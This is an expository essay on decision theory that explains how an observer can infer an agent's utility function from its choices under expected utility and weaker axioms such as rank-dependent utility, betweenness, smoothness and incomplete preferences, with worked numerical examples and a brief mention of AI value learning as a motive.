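# Inferring an agent's preferences when only weak rationality is assumed

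## What an observer can learn from an agent that satisfies every axiom

Preference inference is the attempt to work out an agent's preferences from its choices. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. The result is usually a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Choices alone never determine these numbers, so the observer must also assume something about how choices follow from preferences. The classic assumption is that the agent obeys the axioms of expected utility theory. This is a strong assumption, and people often break the axioms. But an agent that obeys them all is the easiest to learn about, so it makes a useful standard to compare harder cases against.

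In economics, the question goes back to Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 set out to remove subjective preferences from the theory of consumer choice. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, an introduction to the economists' model of choice, describes the resulting approach, called revealed preference. If an agent who picks x when y is available never picks only y from any other set containing both, then, some technicalities aside, an economist can construct a complete and consistent ranking from the choices alone. The chapter rejects the stronger claim that preferences are nothing more than choices. Romeo drinks poison because he believes Juliet is dead, when she is only asleep. He could in fact have eloped with her, but his choice doesn't show that he preferred death. Choices are evidence about preferences only when combined with assumptions about beliefs. Theorems about lotteries (lists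 of outcomes with a probability for each) mostly avoid this difficulty by assuming that the agent and the observer both know the probabilities.

Decision analysts try to elicit a client's utility function because, as Machina (1990) points out in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, anyone who knows it can predict the client's preferences in any risky situation.

A more recent motive comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes a proposal to learn an explicit utility function from human behaviour and have an AI maximise it. Imitating people would at best match human performance. A utility function that captured what people care about would let the AI do better than they could. The essay deliberately grants the proposal unlimited computing power and data, to the point where the observer may put a person in any simulated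 environment, with fake memories, and watch what happens. So a shortage of data can't be what sinks it. The essay's author nonetheless thought the project difficult and probably the wrong aim, mainly because the observer still needs a good model of the mistakes people make. (Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goal from its actions over time, is the closest technical relative.)

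### From choices to a set of utility functions

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) formulates the problem for reward functions, the counterpart of utility functions for behaviour over time, but the idea carries over to utility functions. Let f be the function that takes each possible utility function u to the data that an agent with that u would produce. If the agent's actual utility function is u*, the observer sees f(u*). However long the observer watches, they can't use the data to distinguish u* from any other u for which f(u) = f(u*).

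Econometricians have long worked with the same object. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes their aim as finding every value of the unknown parameters that could have generated the observed distribution, given the assumptions. Inference on this view is a function with two inputs, data D and assumptions A, and its output is a set:

I(D, A) = all utility functions that satisfy A and fit D.

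The identified set contains every preference consistent with the data and the assumptions. More data or stronger assumptions can shrink it but never enlarge it. A large set isn't necessarily a failure, because its importance depends on how the observer uses it. If the same action is best under every preference in the set, the observer doesn't need to choose among them. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), some earlier work could ignore the ambiguity for this reason, and problems appeared when researchers used a recovered reward function in a new environment.

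An observer can get an unhelpful answer because there is too little data, the assumptions are too weak, or the assumptions are false. These problems are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marianne, who prefers bread to pineapple and pineapple to apples. If bread is assigned the number 1 and apples 0, what number should pineapple get?

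Suppose first that Marianne maximises expected utility, and that the observer has seen her choose a sure pineapple over a gamble with a 50 per cent chance of bread and otherwise an apple. If the utilities of apple and bread are set at 0 and 1, the utility of pineapple is above 0.5. The range is wide because the observer has seen only one choice, and further questions will narrow it. But *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that an observer with finitely many choices may fail to recover a utility representation even when all possible choices together would make it unique. Sequences of utility functions can fit larger and larger datasets and yet converge to something other than the function that generated the choices. The paper addresses this by assuming that the prizes are money and that the agent prefers more of it.

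Suppose an observer knows every choice Marianne would ever make between lotteries, but assumes only that she has some consistent ranking of them. Any numbers that put the lotteries in the right order will fit. Pineapple could get 0.01 or 0.99, as long as the other lotteries' numbers preserve the order. More data can't help, because the observer already knows every choice. Skalse and Abate give the equivalent for behaviour over time, where two different reward functions may make exactly the same behaviour optimal. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, urges researchers to separate this identification problem from the statistical problem of having only a sample.

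Finally, suppose that Marianne treats a 70 per cent chance as though it were 60 per cent, and finds pineapple exactly as good as a 70 per cent chance of bread. Pineapple is worth 0.6 to her, but an observer who assumes that she maximises expected utility infers a utility of 0.7. The identified set has one member, so the inference looks like a complete success even though the value is wrong. This is misspecification, which occurs when the observer's behavioural model (the assumption about how utility turns into choices) is false of the agent. Sometimes the observer can detect it because no utility function fits the data. Often they can't, as here, where a single indifference fits the false model perfectly.

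Strengthening weak assumptions tends to introduce false ones. The more an analyst assumes, the less credible the conclusions are. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility" in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice Under Uncertainty*. Expected utility theory makes some of the stronger assumptions.

### The axioms and the theorem

The theory starts from a preference relation over lotteries. Write p ≽ q when the agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with one probability equal to 1, and a lottery whose prizes are themselves lotteries counts as the single lottery with the same final probabilities. For a number α between 0 and 1, the mixture αp + (1−α)r gives p with probability α and r otherwise. There are four axioms:

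- Completeness: for any p and q, either p ≽ q or q ≽ p, or both. Faced with bread and pineapple, Marianne prefers one or is indifferent; she is never simply unable to compare them.
- Transitivity: if p ≽ q and q ≽ r, then p ≽ r. If she prefers bread to pineapple and pineapple to apples, she prefers bread to apples.
- Continuity: if p ≽ q ≽ r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Some gamble between bread and an apple is just as good to her as a sure pineapple.
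- Independence: p ≽ q exactly when αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r, for every lottery r and every α above 0. If she prefers pineapple to apples, she prefers a coin flip between pineapple and carrots to a coin flip between apples and carrots.

Each of these axioms can be disputed, even as a standard of rationality. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* says that being unable to rank two options is not obviously irrational. It also challenges continuity with the example of Arlo, who prefers $100 to $10, and $10 to slow fatal torture. Continuity implies that some gamble between $100 and slow fatal torture is worth at least $10 to him, but it's hard to call him irrational for refusing every such gamble. Transitivity has a better-known defence, the money pump. Someone who prefers x to y, y to z and z to x would pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the option they started with and less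 money.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 what follows from the four together. An agent's preferences satisfy them if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries p and q,

p ≽ q exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ),

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that the two lotteries give to outcome xᵢ. The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility, or at any rate chooses as if it did; the theorem is silent about what goes on in the agent's head. Moreover, u is unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. If v also represents the same preferences in this way, then v = au + b for some a > 0 and some b.

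One half of the uniqueness claim is a line of arithmetic. Because probabilities sum to 1, replacing u by au + b turns every expected utility E into aE + b, and the order of the lotteries stays put. The other half shows where the information comes from. Take a best outcome B, a worst outcome W (assume the agent isn't indifferent between them) and any outcome x. By continuity there is a probability t at which x is exactly as good as the lottery that gives B with probability t and W otherwise. There is only one such t, since a higher chance of B is always better. So every function that represents the preferences by expected utility must satisfy

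u(x) = t·u(B) + (1−t)·u(W).

The agent's choices determine the number t. The observer chooses only u(B) and u(W), as the inventor of a thermometer chooses the numbers for freezing and boiling, and those two values and t then fix every other utility.

Choices between lotteries reveal much more about an agent's utilities than choices between sure outcomes do. Any order-preserving change to the utilities still fits the agent's choices between sure outcomes, but most such changes misrepresent its choices between lotteries. Suppose Marianne's utilities for apple, pineapple and bread are 0, 0.7 and 1. Squaring them gives 0, 0.49 and 1, which preserves the order but wrongly implies that she would give up a sure pineapple for a 60 per cent chance of bread and a 40 per cent chance of apple. Differences in utility can therefore be compared. For Marianne, the step from apple to pineapple is more than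 twice the step from pineapple to bread. The theorem doesn't provide a common scale for two different people, though, because the zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary.

### Measuring the middle prize

The proof doubles as a measurement procedure. Fix u(apple) = 0 and u(bread) = 1. Offer Marianne a choice between a sure pineapple and a lottery that gives bread with probability p and an apple otherwise, and vary p. At p = 0.5 she keeps the pineapple. At 0.75 she takes the gamble. The observer tries a value in between, and so on, until she is indifferent at 0.7. Then

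u(pineapple) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

If each question halves the remaining interval, ten answers leave less than a thousandth of the original interval, so an observer of an agent like this soon has enough data.

With money, the observer can also use what Machina calls the fractile method, which keeps the odds at fifty-fifty and varies the sure amount instead. The observer sets u($0) = 0 and u($1,000) = 1, and asks for the certainty equivalent of a coin flip between the two, which is the sure sum that the agent finds exactly as good. If it is $400, then u($400) = 1/2. The certainty equivalent of a coin flip between $0 and $400 then has utility 1/4, and that of a coin flip between $400 and $1,000 has utility 3/4. The observer can fill in the whole curve by continuing in this way. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the agent maximises expected utility.

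### What independence does for the observer

Independence lets an observer use one measured indifference to predict choices the agent has never been offered. Marianne is indifferent between a sure pineapple and a 70 per cent chance of bread, with an apple otherwise. If each is mixed half and half with a sure apple, independence implies that she is also indifferent between a 50 per cent chance of pineapple and a 35 per cent chance of bread, again with an apple otherwise. So she would take the 50 per cent chance of pineapple over a 30 per cent chance of bread. The same method works for any two lotteries over the three foods. The observer replaces each chance of pineapple with 0.7 times that chance of bread and 0.3 times that chance of apple, then predicts that she will choose the lottery with the higher total chance of bread.

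Machina presents the usual argument for the independence axiom using a coin flip. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets r whatever it chose. If it lands heads, the agent gets p or q, whichever it chose before the flip. The choice makes no difference on tails, and on heads it is a plain choice between p and q, so it seems only sensible to choose as one would without the coin. This argument is about how agents *ought* to choose, but an observer who relies on independence needs the agent to actually choose that way.

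A diagram makes the observer's gain visible. Put the probability of the worst prize on the horizontal axis and the probability of the best prize on the vertical one. The middle prize gets whatever probability is left over, so every lottery over the three prizes is a point in a triangle. A sure pineapple is the corner at the origin, a sure apple the corner on the right, and a sure bread the corner at the top. Moving up or to the left is always an improvement. Write p₁ for the probability of the worst prize, p₃ for that of the best and u for the utility of the middle prize. Expected utility is then p₃ + u(1 − p₁ − p₃), and the lotteries that share a given level of it lie on a line with slope

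u / (1 − u).

The slope of an indifference curve, which joins lotteries that the agent finds equally good, doesn't depend on the level of utility, so the agent's indifference curves are parallel straight lines. Machina notes that the slope of a single curve therefore determines the agent's preferences over the entire triangle. For Marianne, the slope is 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. When the prizes are sums of money, steeper lines indicate greater risk aversion.

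Indifference curves are straight and parallel because of two different uses of the independence axiom. If p and q are equally good, any mixture of them is equally good too, so the whole segment between them lies on one indifference curve and the curves are straight. Mixing both p and q with a third lottery r moves the segment towards r and shortens it without changing its direction. By independence, the ends of the new segment are still equally good, so the curves are parallel. An agent could satisfy the axiom for the first kind of mixture and violate it for the second.

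Without independence, the remaining axioms, even with a preference for better prizes, allow indifference curves to bend and spread in almost any way. A slope measured in one part of the triangle therefore carries no information about the slope elsewhere. If Marianne's curves fan out, a pattern that Machina reports in many people's choices, she might still be indifferent between a sure pineapple and a 70 per cent chance of bread, but also between a 10 per cent chance of pineapple and a 5 per cent chance of bread. The observer would then measure 0.7 near the pineapple corner and 0.5 near the apple corner, even with the same method and equally careful answers.

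## Theorems that replace independence with a weaker axiom and keep one representation

Marianne's two conflicting measurements, 0.7 and 0.5, come from a rule for turning answers into utilities that relies on independence. Decision theorists have kept completeness, transitivity and some form of continuity, and looked for weaker axioms to replace independence that still lead to a definite formula. Rank-dependent utility keeps a single utility function and adds a function that distorts probabilities. Betweenness allows a different utility function for each indifference curve, and smoothness allows a different one around each lottery.

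### Distorted probabilities

In the earlier example of misspecification, Marianne treated a 70 per cent chance of bread as though it were 60 per cent. Several theories of the 1970s described people like her by transforming the probability of each outcome separately, which absurdly allows an agent to prefer an option that is certain to pay less. Suppose an agent's utility equals the number of dollars it receives, and it gives any 50 per cent chance a weight of 0.4. A coin flip between $99 and $100 is then worth 0.4 × 99 + 0.4 × 100 = 79.6, so the agent would rather have a sure $90.

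The economist John Quiggin removed the problem in the early 1980s by transforming the probability of getting an outcome *or anything better*. Abdellaoui (2002), in *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem*, gives the resulting formula, rank-dependent utility, for outcomes x₁ (the worst) to xₙ (the best):

V(p) = u(x₁) + Σ [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] · w(pᵢ*), summing from i = 2 to n,

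where pᵢ* is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The probability weighting function w rises continuously from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. The agent is certain of at least x₁, and each later term adds the gain from moving up one outcome, multiplied by the weighted chance of getting that far. If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. For a lottery that gives a better outcome with probability p and a worse one otherwise, the formula reduces to

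w(p)·u(better) + [1 − w(p)]·u(worse).

These weights sum to 1, so the coin flip between $99 and $100 is always worth at least 99. Marianne is an agent with w(0.7) = 0.6.

Such agents violate independence but satisfy a restricted version called comonotonic independence. When one numbered ticket decides the result of two lotteries, and both pay the same prize on some tickets, independence implies that changing this shared prize never changes which lottery the agent prefers. Comonotonic independence requires this only when the change preserves the rank order of the prizes within each lottery.

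A pair of choices from the economist Maurice Allais shows the difference. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The two problems differ only in the shared prize on 89 of every 100 tickets, which is $1 million in the first and nothing in the second. Independence therefore rules this pattern out, but comonotonic independence allows it because cutting the shared prize to nothing moves it to the bottom of the ranking of prizes.

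### The tradeoff method

The observer now has two unknown functions, u and w, and most answers depend on both. Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown*, found questions in which w cancels out. The observer picks a probability p, two reference sums r and R with R larger than r, and a starting sum x₀ larger than both. The agent then names the sum x₁ that makes these two lotteries equally good:

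- x₁ with probability p, otherwise r
- x₀ with probability p, otherwise R

The extra money on the lucky side exactly makes up for the loss of R − r on the unlucky side. By the two-outcome formula,

w(p)u(x₁) + [1 − w(p)]u(r) = w(p)u(x₀) + [1 − w(p)]u(R),

which rearranges to

w(p)[u(x₁) − u(x₀)] = [1 − w(p)][u(R) − u(r)].

Next the observer puts x₁ where x₀ was, keeps everything else the same, and asks for the sum x₂ that restores indifference. The same steps give

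w(p)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] = [1 − w(p)][u(R) − u(r)].

The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal too. Dividing by w(p), which is above zero, leaves

u(x₂) − u(x₁) = u(x₁) − u(x₀).

The observer has found two equal steps in utility without learning w(p). Further questions extend the sequence to x₃, x₄ and so on. Setting u(x₀) = 0 and u(xₙ) = 1 then gives u(xⱼ) = j/n.

Suppose the agent's utility function is the square root of the sum of money, and the agent treats an even chance as 40 per cent. With r = $100, R = $400 and x₀ = $900, its answers are $2,025 and then $3,600. The square roots of $900, $2,025 and $3,600 are 30, 45 and 60, so the steps are equal in utility. An agent with the same utility function and undistorted probabilities would answer $1,600 and $2,500, which are also evenly spaced in utility.

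The certainty-equivalent method mismeasures the same agent's utilities. A coin flip between $900 and $3,600 is worth 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 30 = 42 to it, so its certainty equivalent is 42², or $1,764. An observer who assumes expected utility will put $1,764 halfway up the utility scale, but the correct amount is $2,025. This error makes the utility function look more curved, and the agent's tastes more cautious, than they are. A partial remedy is to use a probability that people distort less. Wakker and Deneffe report that people on average overweight probabilities below about one third and underweight those above it, so some researchers have used lotteries with a one-third chance of the better prize. This corrects for the average distortion, but a particular person may still distort a probability of one third.

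In the tradeoff method, the observer must keep both reference sums below every rung of the ladder, or both above, because an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Suppose R were $1,600 instead of $400. In the lottery that pays $900 or $1,600, the $900 would be the worse outcome and would get the weight 1 − w(0.5), or 0.6. In the lottery that pays x₁ or $100, x₁ would be the better outcome and would get the weight 0.4, so the two weights would no longer cancel.

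The probability p never enters the calculation, so the observer doesn't need to know it. The lottery can depend on an election or on whether an operation succeeds, as long as the agent gives that event the same weight in every question. In one of Wakker and Deneffe's tests of the method, 54 students and medical residents imagined having one of two diseases, without knowing which, and chose between two operations. The reference outcomes were 2 and 5 years of life, and the ladder started at 6 years. Among the 41 people whose answers the researchers kept, the average rungs were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. So going from 6 to 11.3 years counted for about as much as going from 23.1 to 31.5.

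The same people then gave certainty equivalents for even-chance lotteries over their own range of years. Under expected utility, these should have matched the three middle rungs. They averaged 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years, all significantly lower, as one would expect if people underweight an even chance or overvalue certainty. In a parallel experiment with imaginary investments, the gap was small and not statistically significant. The medical results show that expected utility did not describe the participants' choices, but they don't establish that the ladder was right, because the participants' actual utilities were unknown and everyone answered the tradeoff questions first.

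The method can also produce errors when the theory is true. Each answer becomes part of the next question, so mistakes accumulate. If the mistakes are independent and of similar size, the error in the ninth value in the sequence is about three times the error in the first. People can also take a shortcut and add the same amount each time. Of 81 participants, 16 gave evenly spaced answers, which could reflect either linear utility or this shortcut.

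The ladder does let the observer test the model, because if the model is true, a new pair of reference sums that also makes the step from x₀ to x₁ must reproduce the later steps. *Preference Foundations for Nonexpected Utility* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2003) turns this check into an axiom, comonotonic tradeoff consistency. If the agent's answers to some questions imply that the step from x₀ to x₁ equals the step from x₁ to x₂, its answers to other questions with comonotonic lotteries may not imply that it equals a step from x₁ to something better than x₂. Together with completeness, transitivity, a preference for better outcomes and two technical conditions, the axiom holds exactly when the agent follows the rank-dependent formula. Apart from degenerate cases, u is then unique up to a positive scale factor and an added constant, just as under expected utility, and w is unique. Lotteries with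 two outcomes are enough to determine both functions. With ideal data, an observer of an agent who distorts probabilities therefore needs to ask more questions but can learn just as much about utility.

### Measuring the weighting function

The observer also needs w, because utility alone no longer predicts choices. *Parameter-Free Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (Abdellaoui, 2000) proposes measuring utility first and then the decision weights, without assuming a particular shape for either. Once the ladder is in place, the observer finds the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between a sure xⱼ and a lottery that gives xₙ with probability p and x₀ otherwise. Since u(xₙ) = 1, u(x₀) = 0 and u(xⱼ) = j/n, the formula gives w(p) = j/n.

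Wakker and Deneffe had put questions of this form to some of their participants. To match the first of four rungs, people wanted on average a 53.5 per cent chance of the top rung when the prizes were years of life, and a 35.8 per cent chance when they were money. Taken at face value, w(0.535) is about 0.25 for years of life and w(0.358) is about 0.25 for money, but w isn't supposed to depend on the prizes. The two experiments had different participants, which may explain some of the gap. Wakker and Deneffe also suspected that people who answer in probabilities pay too much attention to probabilities. If so, this way of measuring w is less trustworthy than the ladder it starts from.

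The observer can also make utility cancel and measure w directly. Abdellaoui compares changes in probability by what they offset. With three outcomes, a lottery is a pair of numbers: the chance of getting at least the middle outcome and the chance of getting the best. Suppose that raising the former from β to α exactly makes up for a particular drop in the latter, and that raising it from δ to γ makes up for the same drop. Then

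w(α) − w(β) = w(γ) − w(δ),

whatever the utilities are. Allais's choices have this structure. An increase from a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million to certainty is worth more than a 10 per cent chance of upgrading to $5 million, and an increase from 10 to 11 per cent is worth less. Hence w(1) − w(0.99) is larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10).

Replacing independence with a consistency condition on such comparisons, plus a preference for stochastically better lotteries, again yields rank-dependent utility with a unique w. (One lottery is stochastically better than another if, for every outcome, its chance of giving that outcome or a better one is at least as high, and for some outcome it is higher.) This version works for any set of outcomes, including cars, houses and states of health, which can't be adjusted finely enough for the ladder. In a test with 36 people, two ways of making the same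 comparison gave answers that didn't differ significantly, which supports the theory, though so small a sample could easily miss a modest inconsistency. An increase in probability starting from zero also had more effect than an equal increase elsewhere. Bleichrodt and Pinto (2000), in *A Parameter-Free Elicitation of the Probability Weighting Function*, found the corresponding shape in medical decisions, where w was most often steep near 0 and near 1 and flatter in between.

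### One utility function for each level

An agent with a curved w generally has curved indifference curves in the triangle. Under betweenness, the curves are straight, but their slopes can differ. Dekel (1986), in *An Axiomatic Characterization of Preferences under Uncertainty*, takes the axiom from the economist Chew Soo Hong. Under this axiom, if p is better than q, every mixture of the two is worse than p and better than q. If p and q are equally good, every mixture of them is just as good. For example, if Marianne is indifferent between a pineapple and a 70 per cent chance of bread, she doesn't mind if a coin decides which of them she gets.

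Dekel proved that betweenness, together with completeness, transitivity, a continuity condition and a preference for higher chances of better outcomes, is equivalent to an implicit version of expected utility. Let v be the chance of the best outcome (with the worst otherwise) that is exactly as good as lottery p. Then v is the one number that solves

Σ pᵢu(xᵢ, v) = v,

where u(best, v) = 1 and u(worst, v) = 0 at every v. The formula is implicit because v, the value of the lottery, also determines which utility function to use. The idea of the proof is to take one indifference line, ignore all the others, and draw lines parallel to it across the whole triangle. Those lines belong to an imaginary agent who satisfies independence, and that agent's utility function is u(·, v). Repeating this for each line gives a whole family of utility functions.

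Marianne's two measurements no longer conflict, because the observer has correctly measured two different members of the family. If a sure pineapple is as good as a 70 per cent chance of bread, then u(pineapple, 0.7) = 0.7. If a 10 per cent chance of pineapple is as good as a 5 per cent chance of bread, then 0.1 × u(pineapple, 0.05) = 0.05, so u(pineapple, 0.05) = 0.5. Dekel's proof shows how to measure the rest. The observer chooses a level v and an outcome x that is better than a v chance of the best outcome, then mixes x with the worst outcome until the mixture is as good as that chance. If the mixture gives the worst outcome with probability γ, then u(x, v) = v/(1 − γ). For an outcome that is worse than the v chance, the observer mixes in the best outcome instead.

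The family is as unique as it could be. Any other family û that represents the same preferences must satisfy

û(x, v) = a(v)u(x, v) + b(v),

where a(v) is positive and both a and b vary continuously with v. Under expected utility the observer chooses a zero and a unit once. Here they choose them again at every level, and once they have done so the choices determine everything else. A difference in utility at one level has no fixed exchange rate with a difference at another, however, because the observer could have scaled the two levels differently.

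The observer can no longer apply a measurement made at one level to the next. Under independence, the answer of 0.7 implied that a 50 per cent chance of pineapple was as good as a 35 per cent chance of bread. Under betweenness, even with both of Marianne's answers, the observer knows only that the matching chance of bread is between 5 and 50 per cent. Those limits hold because more food, or better food, is preferable. If she says 30 per cent, then u(pineapple, 0.3) = 0.6, and the observer has one more point on the curve.

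Chew's weighted utility theory, a special case of betweenness, recovers some predictive power by requiring all the indifference lines in the triangle either to be parallel or to meet at a single point when extended. Marianne's two lines fix that point, so her two answers determine every other indifference line in the triangle. The line through a 50 per cent chance of pineapple, for example, gives a prediction of about 29 per cent.

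The observer must also know which weaker axiom the agent satisfies, because a method that works under one can fail under another. The tradeoff method, for example, can give wrong results for an agent that satisfies only betweenness. The lotteries used to find x₂ are better than those used to find x₁, so they lie on a higher indifference curve, which has its own utility function. The right-hand sides of the two equations may then differ, so the rungs need not be evenly spaced at any level.

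Marianne's two answers also fit a rank-dependent agent with u(pineapple) = 0.6, w(0.7) = 0.6 and w(0.05) equal to 0.6 times w(0.10), which overweights small chances in the way seen in the experiments. So the same data imply that pineapple has a utility of 0.6 under the rank-dependent theory, and of 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the level, under betweenness. Offering her a coin flip between a pineapple and a 70 per cent chance of bread can separate the two theories. The coin flip gives bread with probability 0.35, pineapple with probability 0.5 and an apple with probability 0.15. Betweenness implies that she is indifferent between this and a sure pineapple. If w(0.85) = 0.74 and w(0.35) = 0.34, the rank-dependent value of the coin flip is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.4 × 0.34 = 0.58, which is less than 0.6, so she keeps the pineapple.

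### One utility function around each lottery

Machina (1982), in *Expected Utility Analysis without the Independence Axiom*, went further and replaced independence with smoothness alone. The agent's preferences are complete and transitive, and some function V that represents them is differentiable in the probabilities. Indifference curves may bend and spread, but they have no kinks. Any smooth curve looks straight from close enough, and a small region of nearly straight, nearly parallel indifference curves looks like expected utility. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, writes the approximation around a lottery p as

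V(q) − V(p) ≈ Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)·U(xᵢ; p).

The local utility function at p, U(·; p), gives the rate at which V rises as each outcome becomes more likely. The error in the approximation shrinks faster than the distance between p and q, so for small enough changes the agent chooses as though it maximised the expected value of U(·; p).

Machina's simplest example adds a squared term to expected utility:

V(p) = Σ pᵢR(xᵢ) + ½[Σ pᵢS(xᵢ)]², with U(x; p) = R(x) + S(x)·Σ pᵢS(xᵢ).

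Let R be 0, 0.5 and 1 for apple, pineapple and bread, and let S be 0, 1 and 1. An agent that starts with a sure apple has local utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose it can choose either a 1 per cent chance of pineapple or a 0.6 per cent chance of bread, with an apple otherwise. The expected local utility is 0.005 for the pineapple gamble and 0.006 for the bread gamble, so the agent should choose the bread gamble. The formula for V gives the same result.

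When both chances are multiplied by 100, the agent chooses between a sure pineapple and a 60 per cent chance of bread. The local utility function at the apple still ranks the chance of bread higher, by 0.6 to 0.5, but the agent takes the pineapple, because V is 1 for the pineapple and only 0.6 + 0.18 = 0.78 for the chance of bread. The prediction fails because the local utilities change as the chances grow. Near a sure pineapple they are 0, 1.5 and 2, which puts pineapple three quarters of the way from apple to bread instead of halfway. Bardsley (1993) observes in *Local utility functions* that a local utility function doesn't stay the same under large changes in risk. No single utility function can rank both pairs correctly, because with apple at 0 and bread at 1 it would have to put pineapple both below and above 0.6.

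An observer who knows every local utility function can still compare lotteries that are far apart. As the lottery moves in tiny steps from a sure apple to a sure pineapple, the local utility of pineapple rises steadily from 0.5 to 1.5. Its average is 1, which equals the difference in V. Machina shows that adding up small changes this way always recovers V, just as integrating a derivative recovers a function. But the local utility functions must all come from the same V so that their scales match. Choices near p determine U(·; p) only up to a scale factor and a constant, which can differ from lottery to lottery.

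Machina proved that an agent dislikes every increase in risk that leaves the average sum of money unchanged exactly when all its local utility functions are concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. An observer with reason to believe they are all concave could predict such choices without knowing any of the functions in detail. For other choices, smoothness alone helps little with limited data, because it sets no limit on how fast the local utility functions may change from one lottery to another. An observer who has measured the local utility function at one lottery has no guarantee about the function at another, however close the two lotteries are.

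The three approaches overlap but are not neatly nested. Dekel constructs preferences that satisfy betweenness but no differentiable V can represent. Machina (2000), in *Payoff Kinks in Preferences Over Lotteries*, notes that rank-dependent utility fails the original smoothness condition too. Most results about local utility functions still hold for rank-dependent utility under a weaker smoothness condition, but those that depend on small changes in the prizes usually fail.

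### What is left to estimate

The table shows what an observer must find out under each assumption, after choosing the zero and unit of the scale.

| Assumption | With three outcomes | With any sum of money |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | One number | One utility function |
| Rank-dependent utility | One number, and w | One utility function, and w |
| Betweenness | One number for each level | One utility function for each level |
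| Smoothness alone | One number for each lottery | One utility function for each lottery |

With three outcomes, the observer has no more to infer under betweenness than under rank-dependent utility, because a number for each level amounts to a single curve. With many outcomes, the observer has far less to infer under rank-dependent utility, because the same weighting function w applies to all of them, whereas betweenness requires another curve for each additional outcome.

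In every row, an observer with unlimited answers can recover the agent's preferences in full, but those answers identify a single utility function that applies everywhere only in the top two rows. Even in those two rows, the observer has to choose the questions. In the tradeoff method, the agent's answer to one question becomes a prize in the next, and a record of choices the agent made for its own reasons would rarely contain two indifferences that share x₁, r, R and p. The range of outcomes also has to be wide enough. For four people in Wakker and Deneffe's medical experiment, no possible length of life was long enough to make them indifferent, so they had no fourth rung.

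Other weakenings of independence are too weak to determine a single utility function, even from ideal answers. For example, negative certainty independence yields a set of utility functions. It requires only that when the agent finds a lottery at least as good as a sure outcome, this preference holds after both are mixed with the same lottery in the same proportion.

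## Theorems that yield a set of utility functions

Decision theorists first used sets of utility functions to describe agents that satisfy independence but can't compare every pair of lotteries. They later found that such sets also describe many agents that can compare every pair but violate independence.

### Agents that can't compare everything

Even von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. People violate the other axioms too, but Aumann found completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

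Suppose Marianne is certain that pineapple is better than apple and worse than bread, but has never settled by how much. She prefers a sure pineapple to a gamble that gives her bread with a probability below 60 per cent and an apple otherwise, and she prefers the gamble once the probability of bread passes 80 per cent. Between 60 and 80 per cent, she can't say which she prefers. She isn't indifferent, because if she were indifferent between a pineapple and a 70 per cent chance of bread, she would prefer a 71 per cent chance to the pineapple, and she doesn't.

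No single utility function can represent these preferences, because one of any two numbers is always at least as large as the other. Two functions can. Set apple at 0 and bread at 1, and let pineapple be 0.6 under the first function and 0.8 under the second. Marianne finds p at least as good as q exactly when p has at least as high an expected utility under both. Economists call this an expected multi-utility representation, a set U of utility functions such that

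p ≽ q exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ) for every u in U.

*Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proved that such a set exists whenever an agent satisfies all the axioms of expected utility except completeness, with a slightly stronger form of continuity. In the triangle of lotteries over three prizes, two lines now pass through each lottery p. For Marianne, their slopes are 1.5 and 4. The lotteries she prefers to p are above both lines, the ones she likes less are below both, and she can't compare p with the rest. Because of independence, the two slopes are the same for every p, so the observer must measure two numbers instead of one.

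The set U is about as unique as a single utility function is. If p does at least as well as q under two functions, it also does at least as well under their average, so the observer can add the average to U without changing the preferences it represents. The observer can also add a positive multiple of a function in U, a function in U plus a constant, or the limit of a sequence of such functions. *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) states precisely that if U and V represent the same preferences, they generate the same closed convex cone once all constant functions are added to each. In Marianne's case, the observer may include or omit 0.7 as a value for pineapple, but must keep 0.6 and 0.8.

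The width of that interval reflects Marianne's preferences rather than the observer's ignorance, so asking her more questions won't shrink it.

With more than three outcomes, a separate utility interval for each one isn't enough to describe an agent's preferences. Suppose Marianne also likes pears, which are worth 0.5 under the first function and 0.7 under the second. The intervals for pear and pineapple overlap, yet she prefers pineapple without hesitation because it is worth 0.1 more under both functions. An observer who measured each fruit separately would miss this preference. The theorem identifies the whole set of functions, including how the values of different outcomes vary together.

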